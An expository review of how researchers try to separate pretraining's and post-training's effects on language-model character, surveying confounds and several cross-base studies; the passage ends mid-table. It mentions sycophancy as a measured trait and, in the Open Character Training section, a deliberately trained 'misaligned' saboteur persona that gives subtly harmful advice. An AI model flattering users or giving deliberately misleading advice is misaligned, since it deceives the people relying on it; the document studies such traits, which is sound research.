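# Confounds in attributing character differences to base models when post-training is shared

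## Base models, post-training recipes and what a cross-base comparison can show

Developers build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. They first train a network to predict text (pretraining), which produces a base model, and then train the base model further until it works as an assistant (post-training). Assistants differ in manner as well as in skill: one refuses more often, another agrees too readily with the user, and another hedges everything. How much of this comes from pretraining and how much from post-training is an open question. One way to study it is to give several base models the same post-training and attribute any remaining differences to pretraining. This method is vulnerable to confounds, which are differences between the compared models, other than the one under study, that could produce the same result.

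### From pretraining to an assistant

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current version of the whole process for six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a network). In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Four of the six models were trained on 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning other models generated them.

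Mid-training continues the same training for a shorter time on more selected data. For the largest K2-Horizon model, it took about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following, plus records of models carrying out tasks as agents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, gives smaller figures: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The "base" model the team released had been through all three stages. They included instruction data and worked reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training.

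There is no standard boundary between training stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training lacks a standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparation for post-training as one of several purposes of mid-training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which grades developers on how much they disclose about pretraining, has to account for differences in how companies name and divide their stages. A base model is therefore a model released before its developer's post-training, and it may already have had a good deal of mid-training.

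A base model continues the text it is given. After "What is the capital of France?", for example, it may write more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A post-training recipe is the data, algorithms, settings and order of steps that turn a base model into an assistant. A study's starting checkpoint is the exact set of weights to which it applies the recipe. This may be a base model or a model that a developer has already tuned to follow instructions.

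Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training. The model learns to reproduce example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but trainers normally compute the loss only on the response. Before the model receives a conversation, a chat template marks where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end, and sometimes adds default text. Templates differ between model families.

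Preference training works from pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. A reward model, trained on such pairs, gives each response a score r, and trainers fit it so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

A response that scores one point higher than another thus has a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. It widens the gap in probability between preferred and rejected responses, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this step.

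Real recipes combine these methods in sequence. Tülu 3, an open recipe, uses about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Trainers have applied it to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM models, so sharing one recipe across several bases is ordinary practice, even outside experiments. Researchers with less computing power often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, rank-16 additions mean training 131,072 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

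### What researchers measure as character

Character here means stable tendencies in a model's behaviour: its values, traits, readiness to refuse, and sycophancy (going along with users at the expense of accuracy). *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring character, uses the word similarly, for traits in how models respond that ordinary benchmarks miss.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured character differences between models in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, gave them to twelve leading models, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Where the developers' written guidelines were ambiguous, Claude models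 leaned towards ethical responsibility, Gemini towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok towards efficiency. But every company has its own base models and its own post-training recipes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the differences comes from each. Zhang and colleagues attribute character to signals from both pretraining and post-training.

Models' answers about themselves are a poor substitute for observations of their behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as over-refusal and unsolicited disclaimers, and recruited 151 people to rate open-ended answers from the same models. The questionnaire answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was slightly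 less guarded than the average model by its own answers but well above average in the human ratings. The title of *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) states a broader criticism. A cross-base study that relies on questionnaires could therefore find a repeatable difference that has little to do with how the assistants act.

### The inference from a shared recipe

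Companies vary the base and the recipe together, so researchers may try to isolate the base's effect by holding the recipe constant. If they apply one recipe to bases A and B and the two assistants differ in character, they infer that pretraining made the difference, because the recipe was the same. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) sets out a version of this logic for cognitive biases, alongside the rival hypotheses that biases come from the instruction data or from an interaction between pretraining and that data.

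There is a decent theoretical reason to expect the base to leave a trace. Lambert derives the distribution of responses that preference training would reach if it solved its problem exactly:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

After this step, the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to its earlier probability, π_ref, times a factor that grows with the reward. The setting β limits how far the model moves. Suppose only two replies are possible, a flattering one and a candid one. A starts out twice as likely to flatter as to be candid, B is the reverse, and the reward is strong enough to multiply the odds of candour by four. A's share of candid replies rises from 33% to 67%, and B's from 67% to 89%. The same reward makes both more candid but leaves them 22 points apart.

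So a difference between the bases can remain after a shared recipe even when training works perfectly. But the formula takes the starting probabilities as given, and pretraining text is only one of the things that shape them. The argument supports the conclusion that something about A and B differed. It takes further support to conclude that their pretraining text differed and that this caused the remaining difference.

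### A base model is a bundle

Base models can differ in many ways at once, as two of the K2 Team's models show. According to *K2-Horizon*, the 3.7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens and has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, while the 0.9-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.03 trillion and has a vocabulary of 64,256. The smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so the team lengthened the context window in one training stage to compensate. The learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes, stayed constant through pretraining for the larger model and fell gradually for the smaller one. Their mid-training also differed. If the two behaved differently after identical post-training, pretraining data would be only one of about six possible causes.

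The same family also contains the reverse case, four models that share a pretraining corpus and recipe but differ in size (3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters). The 36-billion model also has a different architecture. If these four models received the same post-training and still differed in character, a difference in pretraining corpus could not be the cause. A researcher who didn't know they shared a corpus, reasoning in the usual way, would still attribute the differences to the corpus.

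The confounds that need attention are these:

- Size and architecture may affect how closely a model fits the post-training examples and how it extends them to new situations.
- Two tokenizers turn the same training example into different sequences, often of different lengths.
- One base may have met the chat template in mid-training, while another sees its markers for the first time during SFT.
- A learning rate or training length that suits one base may leave another undertrained or unstable.
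- A base that has already practised on instruction data starts post-training partway along the road.
- Training history matters apart from its data: as the title of *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) states, later SFT works better when developers do not lower the learning rate during pretraining.
- Two runs of one recipe on one base can end in somewhat different assistants if they use a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as data order.
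- Measured character shifts with the sampled responses, the wording of the prompts and the judge.

Instruction data is hard to classify. If a developer adds assistant-style dialogues during the last few per cent of the base model's training run, their effects are literally part of pretraining. But a reader told that "pretraining shapes character" will probably think of books and web pages. Studies need to specify which kind of data their claims cover.

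Starting checkpoints can differ in far fewer ways than this. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of Nvidia's Nemotron models with and without extra mid-training on software-engineering data, after identical SFT. For the smaller model, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 60.7 to 64.5. Both arms had the same size, architecture, tokenizer and earlier history, so the added mid-training is a reasonable explanation for the gain, apart from run-to-run noise. The study measured coding skill, but the same design could be used to study character.

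### Three meanings of "the same recipe"

Even the shared half of the comparison is less definite than it sounds.

"The same" recipe can mean identical settings, with the same data, algorithm, learning rate and number of steps for every base. Singhal and colleagues used it in this sense, which works well for two copies of one model but less well for different bases. When the K2 Team ran its reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics on the 0.9-billion-parameter model, the model's outputs lost variety, which *K2-Horizon* calls entropy collapse, and the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and code. If somebody had scored the collapsed model's character and compared it with that of a larger model in the same family, the result would mostly have reflected a bad match between model and settings.

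It can also mean an identical tuning procedure, in which the researcher searches over settings in the same way for each base, with the same budget, and keeps the best run. Practitioners already work like this. Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range for any new base and then narrowing in, and Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times while varying the settings. This gives each base a fair chance, but the bases end up with different settings. The researcher also has to choose how to measure the best run, usually with a capability benchmark, and two runs that score equally on mathematics may differ in sycophancy.

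The last meaning is training to an equal result, where training continues until every base reaches the same level on a chosen measure, such as instruction following. In Lambert's account, the reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was similar in that it ran "until convergence" rather than for a set number of steps. Matching the result answers the objection that one base absorbed the recipe less well. But the slower base then receives more training, and so more exposure to whatever character the post-training data carry. And if the measure overlaps with character, as a reward for polite answers would, matching on it removes part of the difference the study was designed to find.

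Using identical settings shows what one exact treatment does to each base. Using an identical tuning procedure shows what a competent trainer would get out of each base. Matching the results shows which differences remain once the assistants are equally good at something. These comparisons could easily give different answers.

### Two bases and two recipes

Suppose the confounds in the recipe have been dealt with, and each score below is the percentage of test prompts on which an assistant goes along with a user's mistaken claim. The numbers are invented.

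| | Base A | Base B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe 1 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Recipe 2 | 40 | 46 | −6 |
| Average | 50 | 48 | +2 |

A team that used only recipe 1 would report that A's pretraining makes the assistant more sycophantic by 10 points, while a team that used only recipe 2 would report that B's pretraining does so by 6 points. Both measurements would be correct. Compared with recipe 1, recipe 2 lowers A's score by 20 points and B's by only 4, so which base appears more sycophantic depends on the recipe.

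Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the base depends on the recipe or, equally, that the effect of the recipe depends on the base. If B had scored 30 under recipe 2, A would have led by 10 both times, there would have been no interaction, and one recipe would have been enough to find the gap. In the table, the base effect averages +2, which doesn't describe the effect under either recipe, and a third recipe could move the average either way. Detecting an interaction requires a crossed design, in which every base goes through every recipe. A study with a single shared recipe produces only one row of the table, which isn't enough to show whether the gap between bases depends on the recipe.

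Such interactions do occur. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same reinforcement-learning recipe strongly improved reasoning on a Qwen base but failed entirely on a Llama base, and attributes the difference to mid-training. Early runs by Singhal and colleagues show a milder interaction. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, the advantage from mid-training was 8.2 points after a short SFT run and 3.7 after a full one, while on SWE-bench Verified it grew from 0.8 to 3.8. Some of these changes may be noise. Both examples concern skills, and character could be more or less stable.

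*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the post-training recipe matters for character. Models built from the same base with different post-training gave way to users on different questions. An assistant's own checkpoint after DPO predicted most of its final pattern, a sibling from the same base predicted far less, and the base predicted least. Models that skipped SFT were a partial exception, with the base predicting between 0.33 and 0.94 of the pattern.

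Cross-base studies try to estimate pretraining's share, which is the part of the variation in character across a stated set of models that is due to what they were pretrained on. This share depends on the set, since it will be small if the corpora are nearly identical and larger if they are very different, whatever the recipe. A crossed design with enough bases and recipes can divide the variation between base, recipe and their interaction. However, if the bases are ordinary released models, the part assigned to the base reflects every difference between them, including size, tokenizer and training history as well as pretraining data.

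## Experiments that give different base models the same post-training

Five teams have given several models the same or nearly the same post-training and compared the results. They measured cognitive biases, politeness, the words that reward models prefer, trained personas, and stances on political questions. The starting model usually affected the results, but the size of the effect varied widely. In three of the studies, the starting models were assistants that Meta, Google or Alibaba had already post-trained, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to pretraining.

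### Swapping instruction data between OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues crossed two true base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google, with two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, while Flan collects more than a thousand language tasks as single questions with single answers. The team cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2 in size. They trained each of the four combinations with three seeds, for a total of twelve models.

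They picked these bases partly because the developers' own tuning had shifted the models' biases in opposite directions. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo's score fell from 0.04 to −0.32 after tuning, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50. If the instruction data had caused this contrast, swapping the datasets should have swapped the biases.

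Each bias score compares two versions of a question. In the anchoring test, a manager must decide what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. One version asks for the share, and the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model's answers rise after the irrelevant number, the score is positive. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic bias. Thirty of the 32 biases have 1,000 test cases each.

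To compare whole patterns, the team listed a model's 32 scores in a bias vector, which works like a set of coordinates: models with similar biases lie close together. They then asked whether the models cluster better by base or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, take the average distance a to the other models in its group and the average distance b to the models in the other group, and compute

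s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is the average of s over all models. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score of 0 means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other. The models scored 0.104 when grouped by base. They scored 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, not far above the 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that searched for the best two groups also reached 0.104.

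The base accounted for more of the pattern than the instruction data did, but neither accounted for much. Two models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and two with different bases were 1.33 apart, so sharing a base brought models about 11% closer. Sharing instruction data brought them about 4% closer. When the team used one number per scenario, 6,000 per model instead of 32, the scores were 0.066 by base and 0.034 by instruction data, both better than chance.

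The individual biases also behave differently from one another. These are mean scores over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

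The framing effect (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and belief bias vary with the base model. Loss aversion varies with the instruction data, appearing after Tulu-2 but not after Flan on either base. The endowment effect (overvaluing what one already owns) looks like an interaction between base model and instruction data, because OLMo scores much lower after Tulu-2 than after Flan, while T5 scores slightly higher. However, the three T5 runs on Flan ranged from −0.51 to 0.34, so much of that pattern could be noise between seeds. Many of the other biases are near zero or too variable to classify.

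### What else differed between OLMo and T5

OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining text. T5 has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion. It also has a different architecture, with one network that processes the input and another that generates the output. Its developers trained it to fill in missing stretches of text instead of always predicting the next token.

The fine-tuning differed as well. Itzhak and colleagues kept most of the original developers' settings for each base, so OLMo trained in batches of 128 examples for about 5,500 steps and T5 in batches of 64 for about 16,000. OLMo trained on about 700,000 examples, or roughly two passes through the data, and T5 on just over a million, or roughly three passes. Context lengths and numerical precision also differed. The team used LoRA to save computing power and tuned its learning rate, rank and scaling by score on MMLU,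 a multiple-choice knowledge test.

LoRA may affect these results more than it seems to. The framing effect is the clearest base effect in the table above, with OLMo far ahead of T5, but in the developers' own fully tuned models, T5 scores higher (0.44) than OLMo (0.35). Across all the biases, the LoRA models' scores, averaged over seeds, correlated with those of the fully tuned originals at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the LoRA models only roughly approximate the originals.

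The team also checked its result on six fully tuned models released by others, three based on Llama-2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. Each had been trained on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. The two bases are the same size and have similar architectures, which removes two of the main objections. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data, similar to the earlier result.

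This replication is weaker than it looks. Six models can split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by base would come out best by chance one time in ten. All three Mistral models came from DICE, while the Llama-2 models came from the Allen Institute for AI and the Vicuna project. No developer trained models on both bases, so the clusters could partly reflect differences in how the developers train.

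Even if models grouped cleanly by base, pretraining data might not be the reason. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models from scratch and gradually removed the differences in size and training configuration. A classifier could still identify which model had written a text more often than chance, even when the models had trained on the same dataset. Models that share a base also share any accidental features its training run produced, and may resemble each other for that reason. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora, which would have separated the effect of the corpus from that of many other differences between bases, but judged it too expensive.

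### Politeness after two datasets and two algorithms

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, also varied the training algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization), which made eight combinations. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model. HH-RLHF contains human preferences collected by Anthropic that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback contains synthetic ratings that emphasise instruction following, truthfulness and honesty. Each combination got one pass of SFT on the preferred responses and one pass of preference training, with the same learning rates and batch sizes for both models.

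The test came from a psychology experiment on white lies. Someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases (four descriptions and their negations). When people try to be both kind and informative about a one-star cake, they often call it "not amazing", which hints at the truth and spares the baker's feelings.

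Psychologists have a mathematical model of such choices. It gives each phrase a total utility and makes phrases with a higher utility more likely:

P(phrase) ∝ exp(α · [ω_inf · information + ω_soc · kindness + ω_pre · impression]).

A phrase scores well on information if a listener could work out the star rating from it, and on kindness if the listener would infer a high rating. The impression term is high if the phrase would lead a listener to think the speaker balances information against kindness in a certain proportion, φ. At φ = 1 the speaker wants to seem purely informative, and at φ = 0 purely kind. The weights ω set how much each term counts, and α sets how consistently the speaker chooses the phrase with the highest total.

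Murthy and colleagues inferred the values of φ, α and ω that best explain the phrases each language model picked. This method relies on choices, which avoids the problems with self-reports. For comparison, people in the original experiment had a φ of 0.49 when told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind.

Across both datasets and both algorithms, Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did and less on making an impression. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information for both models, and HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness. But the two models changed differently and did not converge. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

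φ was the exception. After DPO, Qwen's φ was close to 1 on both datasets, while Llama's was more balanced but still leaned towards information. After PPO, φ ended near 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset. The effect of the starting model on φ therefore depended on the algorithm, which a team using only DPO or only PPO would have missed.

Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model and pretraining data "may have an outsized impact". The design doesn't support the claim about pretraining data, because both starting checkpoints were instruct releases and their differences include the effects of Alibaba's and Meta's post-training. The team suggests that the shared SFT stage may have reduced the differences between models, but one pass of SFT could well have left much of the developers' post-training in place. The error bars reflect uncertainty in the fit of the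 politeness model and variation across three wordings of the question, but not variation across repeated training runs.

### How one reward preserves a difference between bases

DPO and PPO both tie a model to its starting point through the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In Lambert's formula from the previous section, the exact result is each reply's earlier probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) write that factor as exp(β · r) in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, so in their version a larger β gives the reward more influence and ties the model less closely to the base.

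The formula becomes easier to interpret if we compare two possible replies, y₁ and y₂. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds:

π_r(y₁) / π_r(y₂) = [π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂)] · exp(β · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]).

The last factor contains only the reward, so it is the same for every base, and training two bases on a shared reward leaves the ratio of their odds unchanged. If base A's odds were sixteen times base B's before training, they will still be sixteen times B's afterwards.

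Shared post-training can, however, effectively erase a behavioural difference between base models. Suppose model A answers a question with "freedom" 80% of the time and "love" 20% of the time, while model B does the reverse. If the reward is the same for both words, those rates don't change. If the reward multiplies the odds of "love" by ten, A says "freedom" 29% of the time and B 2%. If it multiplies them by a thousand, both say "love" more than 99% of the time, and no ordinary test would find the difference. The base model's influence should therefore be clearest where the reward doesn't favour any answer, and weaker where the reward is strong or training does little to keep the model close to its base.

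The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, may explain why φ converged under PPO and not under DPO. Murthy and colleagues used a very weak penalty of 0.001 in PPO and set the corresponding parameter in DPO to 0.1, though the two numbers are not directly comparable because the rewards are on different scales. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) varied the penalty in PPO and found that a strong one kept a model's expressed values close to where they started, while a weaker one let them move further. In its main runs, PPO changed those values very little, unlike φ. The strength of the penalty may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

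One pass over a dataset may stop well short of the end point that the formula describes. In the Murthy study, π_base is an instruct model after a further round of SFT, so the formula preserves the influence of all training up to that point.

### Reward models that prefer "freedom" or "love"

The calculation above assumed that A and B receive the same reward. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a language model, so the reward can also be influenced by the base model underneath it. Christian and colleagues studied this by having reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, or individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, or relationships (love, family, friendship).

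They first tested ten leading public reward models, six built from Llama 3 models and four from Gemma 2 models, on 54 versions of the question. The Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the ten top-scoring words for a Llama reward model still included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), while those for a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words.

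Half of the questions asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. This is a good check, because a model that merely favours certain words would favour them in both cases. The pattern reversed for agency and communion, as it should if the scores reflect values. The team also tested words for five moral concerns, with mixed results. The pattern reversed for care, but for authority, loyalty and sanctity the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, so those three differences could reflect a preference for certain words.

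The ten public models are a flawed comparison of bases because they also differ in size and training. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while five of the six Llama models have 8 billion. Several developers made the models, using different data and methods. In at least one case, though, a single developer used the same preference data on both families, and "Love" still ranked first for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama.

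Christian and colleagues then looked for the same preference in the models that reward models are trained from. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion nouns, in both the pretrained and instruct versions. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the 82 lowercase nouns that are single tokens in both models' vocabularies. Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion in both versions. The result for the pretrained models is the strongest evidence in the study because it shows that the difference existed before Meta's and Google's main post-training, though it does not show which part of pretraining produced it.

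The formula also works in reverse. Given any two models, one can treat the second as a reward-tuned version of the first and ask what reward would have produced it. Up to a scale and a constant, the answer is the difference in log-probability. On its own, this difference gives extreme values to junk words that neither model would ever say, so the team weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

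score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

The reward that would turn the small Gemma assistant into the small Llama one ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, above only the double asterisk that marks bold text.

The team repeated this with one question for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 assistants (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 assistants (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, so the direction of the difference did not depend on size. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the Gemma model in every case and with the size of the Llama model with one exception. Some of this growth may occur because larger models settle more firmly on one answer, since the score gives more weight to likely words. Either way, comparing a 27-billion-parameter Gemma with an 8-billion-parameter Llama mixes the effect of family with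 an effect of size.

### Training reward models with identical settings

To remove the differences in data and method, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both with two passes through the same data, LoRA with rank 32, a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16. The data was either about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

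With the Skywork data, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start of training, narrowed for about the first third, and then stayed level without closing. The amount of data affected the gap more than its source, which made little difference. The team estimates that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. However, every run made two passes over its data, so the models with more data also trained for longer (about 1,600 steps for 13,000 pairs and about 13,000 steps for 106,000). The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of longer training.

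The result also did not carry over to a third family. A reward model trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma's did. Its distance from the others did not shrink during training on Skywork, and if anything grew. A gap also remained after the largest run on Unified Feedback. With Qwen included, the results show at most that whether enough preference data removes the base model's influence depends on the base model. A study of Llama and Gemma alone might have concluded that it does. Two other public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also kept a large gap after a different team trained them on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model, which could explain the gap.

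These runs are better controlled than the comparison of ten public models, but they started from instruct checkpoints. The agreement with the pretrained log-probabilities makes it plausible that the differences in agency and communion originated in pretraining, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining gap between the trained reward models came from pretraining rather than from Meta's and Google's own tuning. Reward models also only score text, so these runs don't show how much an assistant's conduct would change after training on the scores, though the formula gives reason to expect some effect.

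The study also bears on Murthy's result, because one of the ten public models, ArmoRM, comes from Llama 3 8B and supplied the reward in all of Murthy and colleagues' PPO runs. Qwen and Llama were therefore both trained towards a Llama-based model's scores when they converged on a φ of 0.7, whereas the DPO runs had no shared reward model. ArmoRM's developers had also trained it partly on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which would make the two datasets look more alike under PPO.

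### Recipes that target the measured trait

The recipes so far were designed for general helpfulness, and the researchers measured another property as a secondary question. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) instead used a recipe designed to instil a chosen character, and applied it to the instruct releases of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The team wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas. These included sarcastic, loving and sycophantic personas, and a "misaligned" saboteur that gives subtly harmful advice.

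Training had two stages. In the first, GLM 4.5 Air answered prompts while playing the persona, and the student model answered the same prompts normally. The team then used DPO to train the student to prefer GLM's answers to its own. In the second stage, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the team fine-tuned it on both.

To measure character, they told a model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it in its reply without naming it. A judge then inferred the choice from the reply. Repeating this 25,000 times with about 150 traits gave a ranking of each model's preferences. Before training, Qwen tended towards methodical and formal traits, Llama towards colloquial ones, and Gemma towards excitable and even anxious ones. The average rank correlation between the models rose from 0.44 before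 training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

So a recipe that targets character directly can override much of the difference between starting models. The formula predicts this for a strong reward, though it doesn't cover the second stage, which was SFT. The figure may slightly overstate the agreement, because a rank correlation ignores the strength of preferences, which increased in all three models, and because GLM 4.5 Air both taught the persona and judged the results.

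The models also responded to the training to different degrees. In one test, the untrained model gave the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier recognised the right persona with a score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.95 for Llama and Gemma but 0.86 for Qwen. The models differed more with the misaligned persona. All three scored about 59% on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, before training, but afterwards Llama scored 42%, Gemma 49% and Qwen 53%. The persona's instructions encourage misleading answers, so Llama's larger drop may mean that it absorbed the persona most thoroughly, or that it lost more knowledge.

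These differences are hard to attribute to the starting weights alone, because the three models did not train on the same data. Each model generated its own rejected answers for the first stage and all of its training text for the second. Although the procedure was the same, models that started with different manners produced different training examples. This is reasonable in a practical recipe and common in reinforcement learning, but in an attribution study it gives the starting model a second way to influence the result.

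Bhatia and colleagues also measured something that their training data contained. They started from true base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) and fine-tuned each on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks. They then asked 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

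The models' answers shifted toward the most common stance in their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples took a neutral stance, and 67% of the Alpaca ones took a supportive stance. After training on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, its probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The other models showed the same general pattern. Subsequent preference training on ordinary datasets changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected responses mostly took the same stance.

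Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned true bases on two datasets, but found that the base mattered more. The experiments measured different things, which may explain the apparent contradiction. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers that take a stance or avoid one, so training on them directly affects the trait. Few instruction examples have much to do with the endowment effect or anchoring, so a model may fall back on its earlier tendencies there. Bhatia and colleagues also updated all the weights for three passes, while Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA. Bhatia and colleagues left separating the base's share from the data's share to future work.

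### Several recipes on one base

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite design and shows how much the range of recipes matters. It compares four public assistants built on Llama-3.1-8B: Meta's own, two stages of Tülu 3, and a version that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model. The assistants replied to forum posts and to each other, and the team counted replies that contained hedging phrases.

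When Meta's assistant spoke first, another copy of it hedged in 40% of replies, compared with 28% and 29% for the Tülu versions and 20% for DeepSeek's. Versions built on the same base therefore differed by up to 20 percentage points. The team's headline figure is for the effect of the conversation partner. DeepSeek's version hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but in 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. That 18-point shift was larger than any hedging gap between the four model families the team compared, which included Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek.

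This does not refute the claim that bases matter, because the assistants from different families were the developers' own releases, each with its own base and recipe, so the comparison never held the recipe fixed. The hedging measure is also crude. It looks for 18 phrases and agreed only moderately well with a language-model judge on the Llama assistants (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the experiment shows how much assistants built on the same base can differ when their recipes are as different as Meta's and DeepSeek's. Itzhak and colleagues compared two instruction datasets and used the same kind of training for both. When recipes are that similar, the base will tend to account for more of the variation, so its share depends on the choice of recipes as much as on pretraining.

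### The confounds in each study

The table below covers the studies that gave several models the same post-training. Every row compares different model families, so the models differ in tokenizer, pretraining procedure and pretraining text.

| Study | Starting checkpoints | Sizes | Training settings | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues, OLMo and T5 | Base | 7B and 11B, with different architectures | Different batch sizes, steps and context lengths | Same |
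| Itzhak and colleagues, Llama-2 and Mistral | Base | Both 7B | Set by different trainers | Same named datasets |
| Murthy and colleagues | Instruct | 7B and 8B | Same | Same, with a Llama reward model for PPO |
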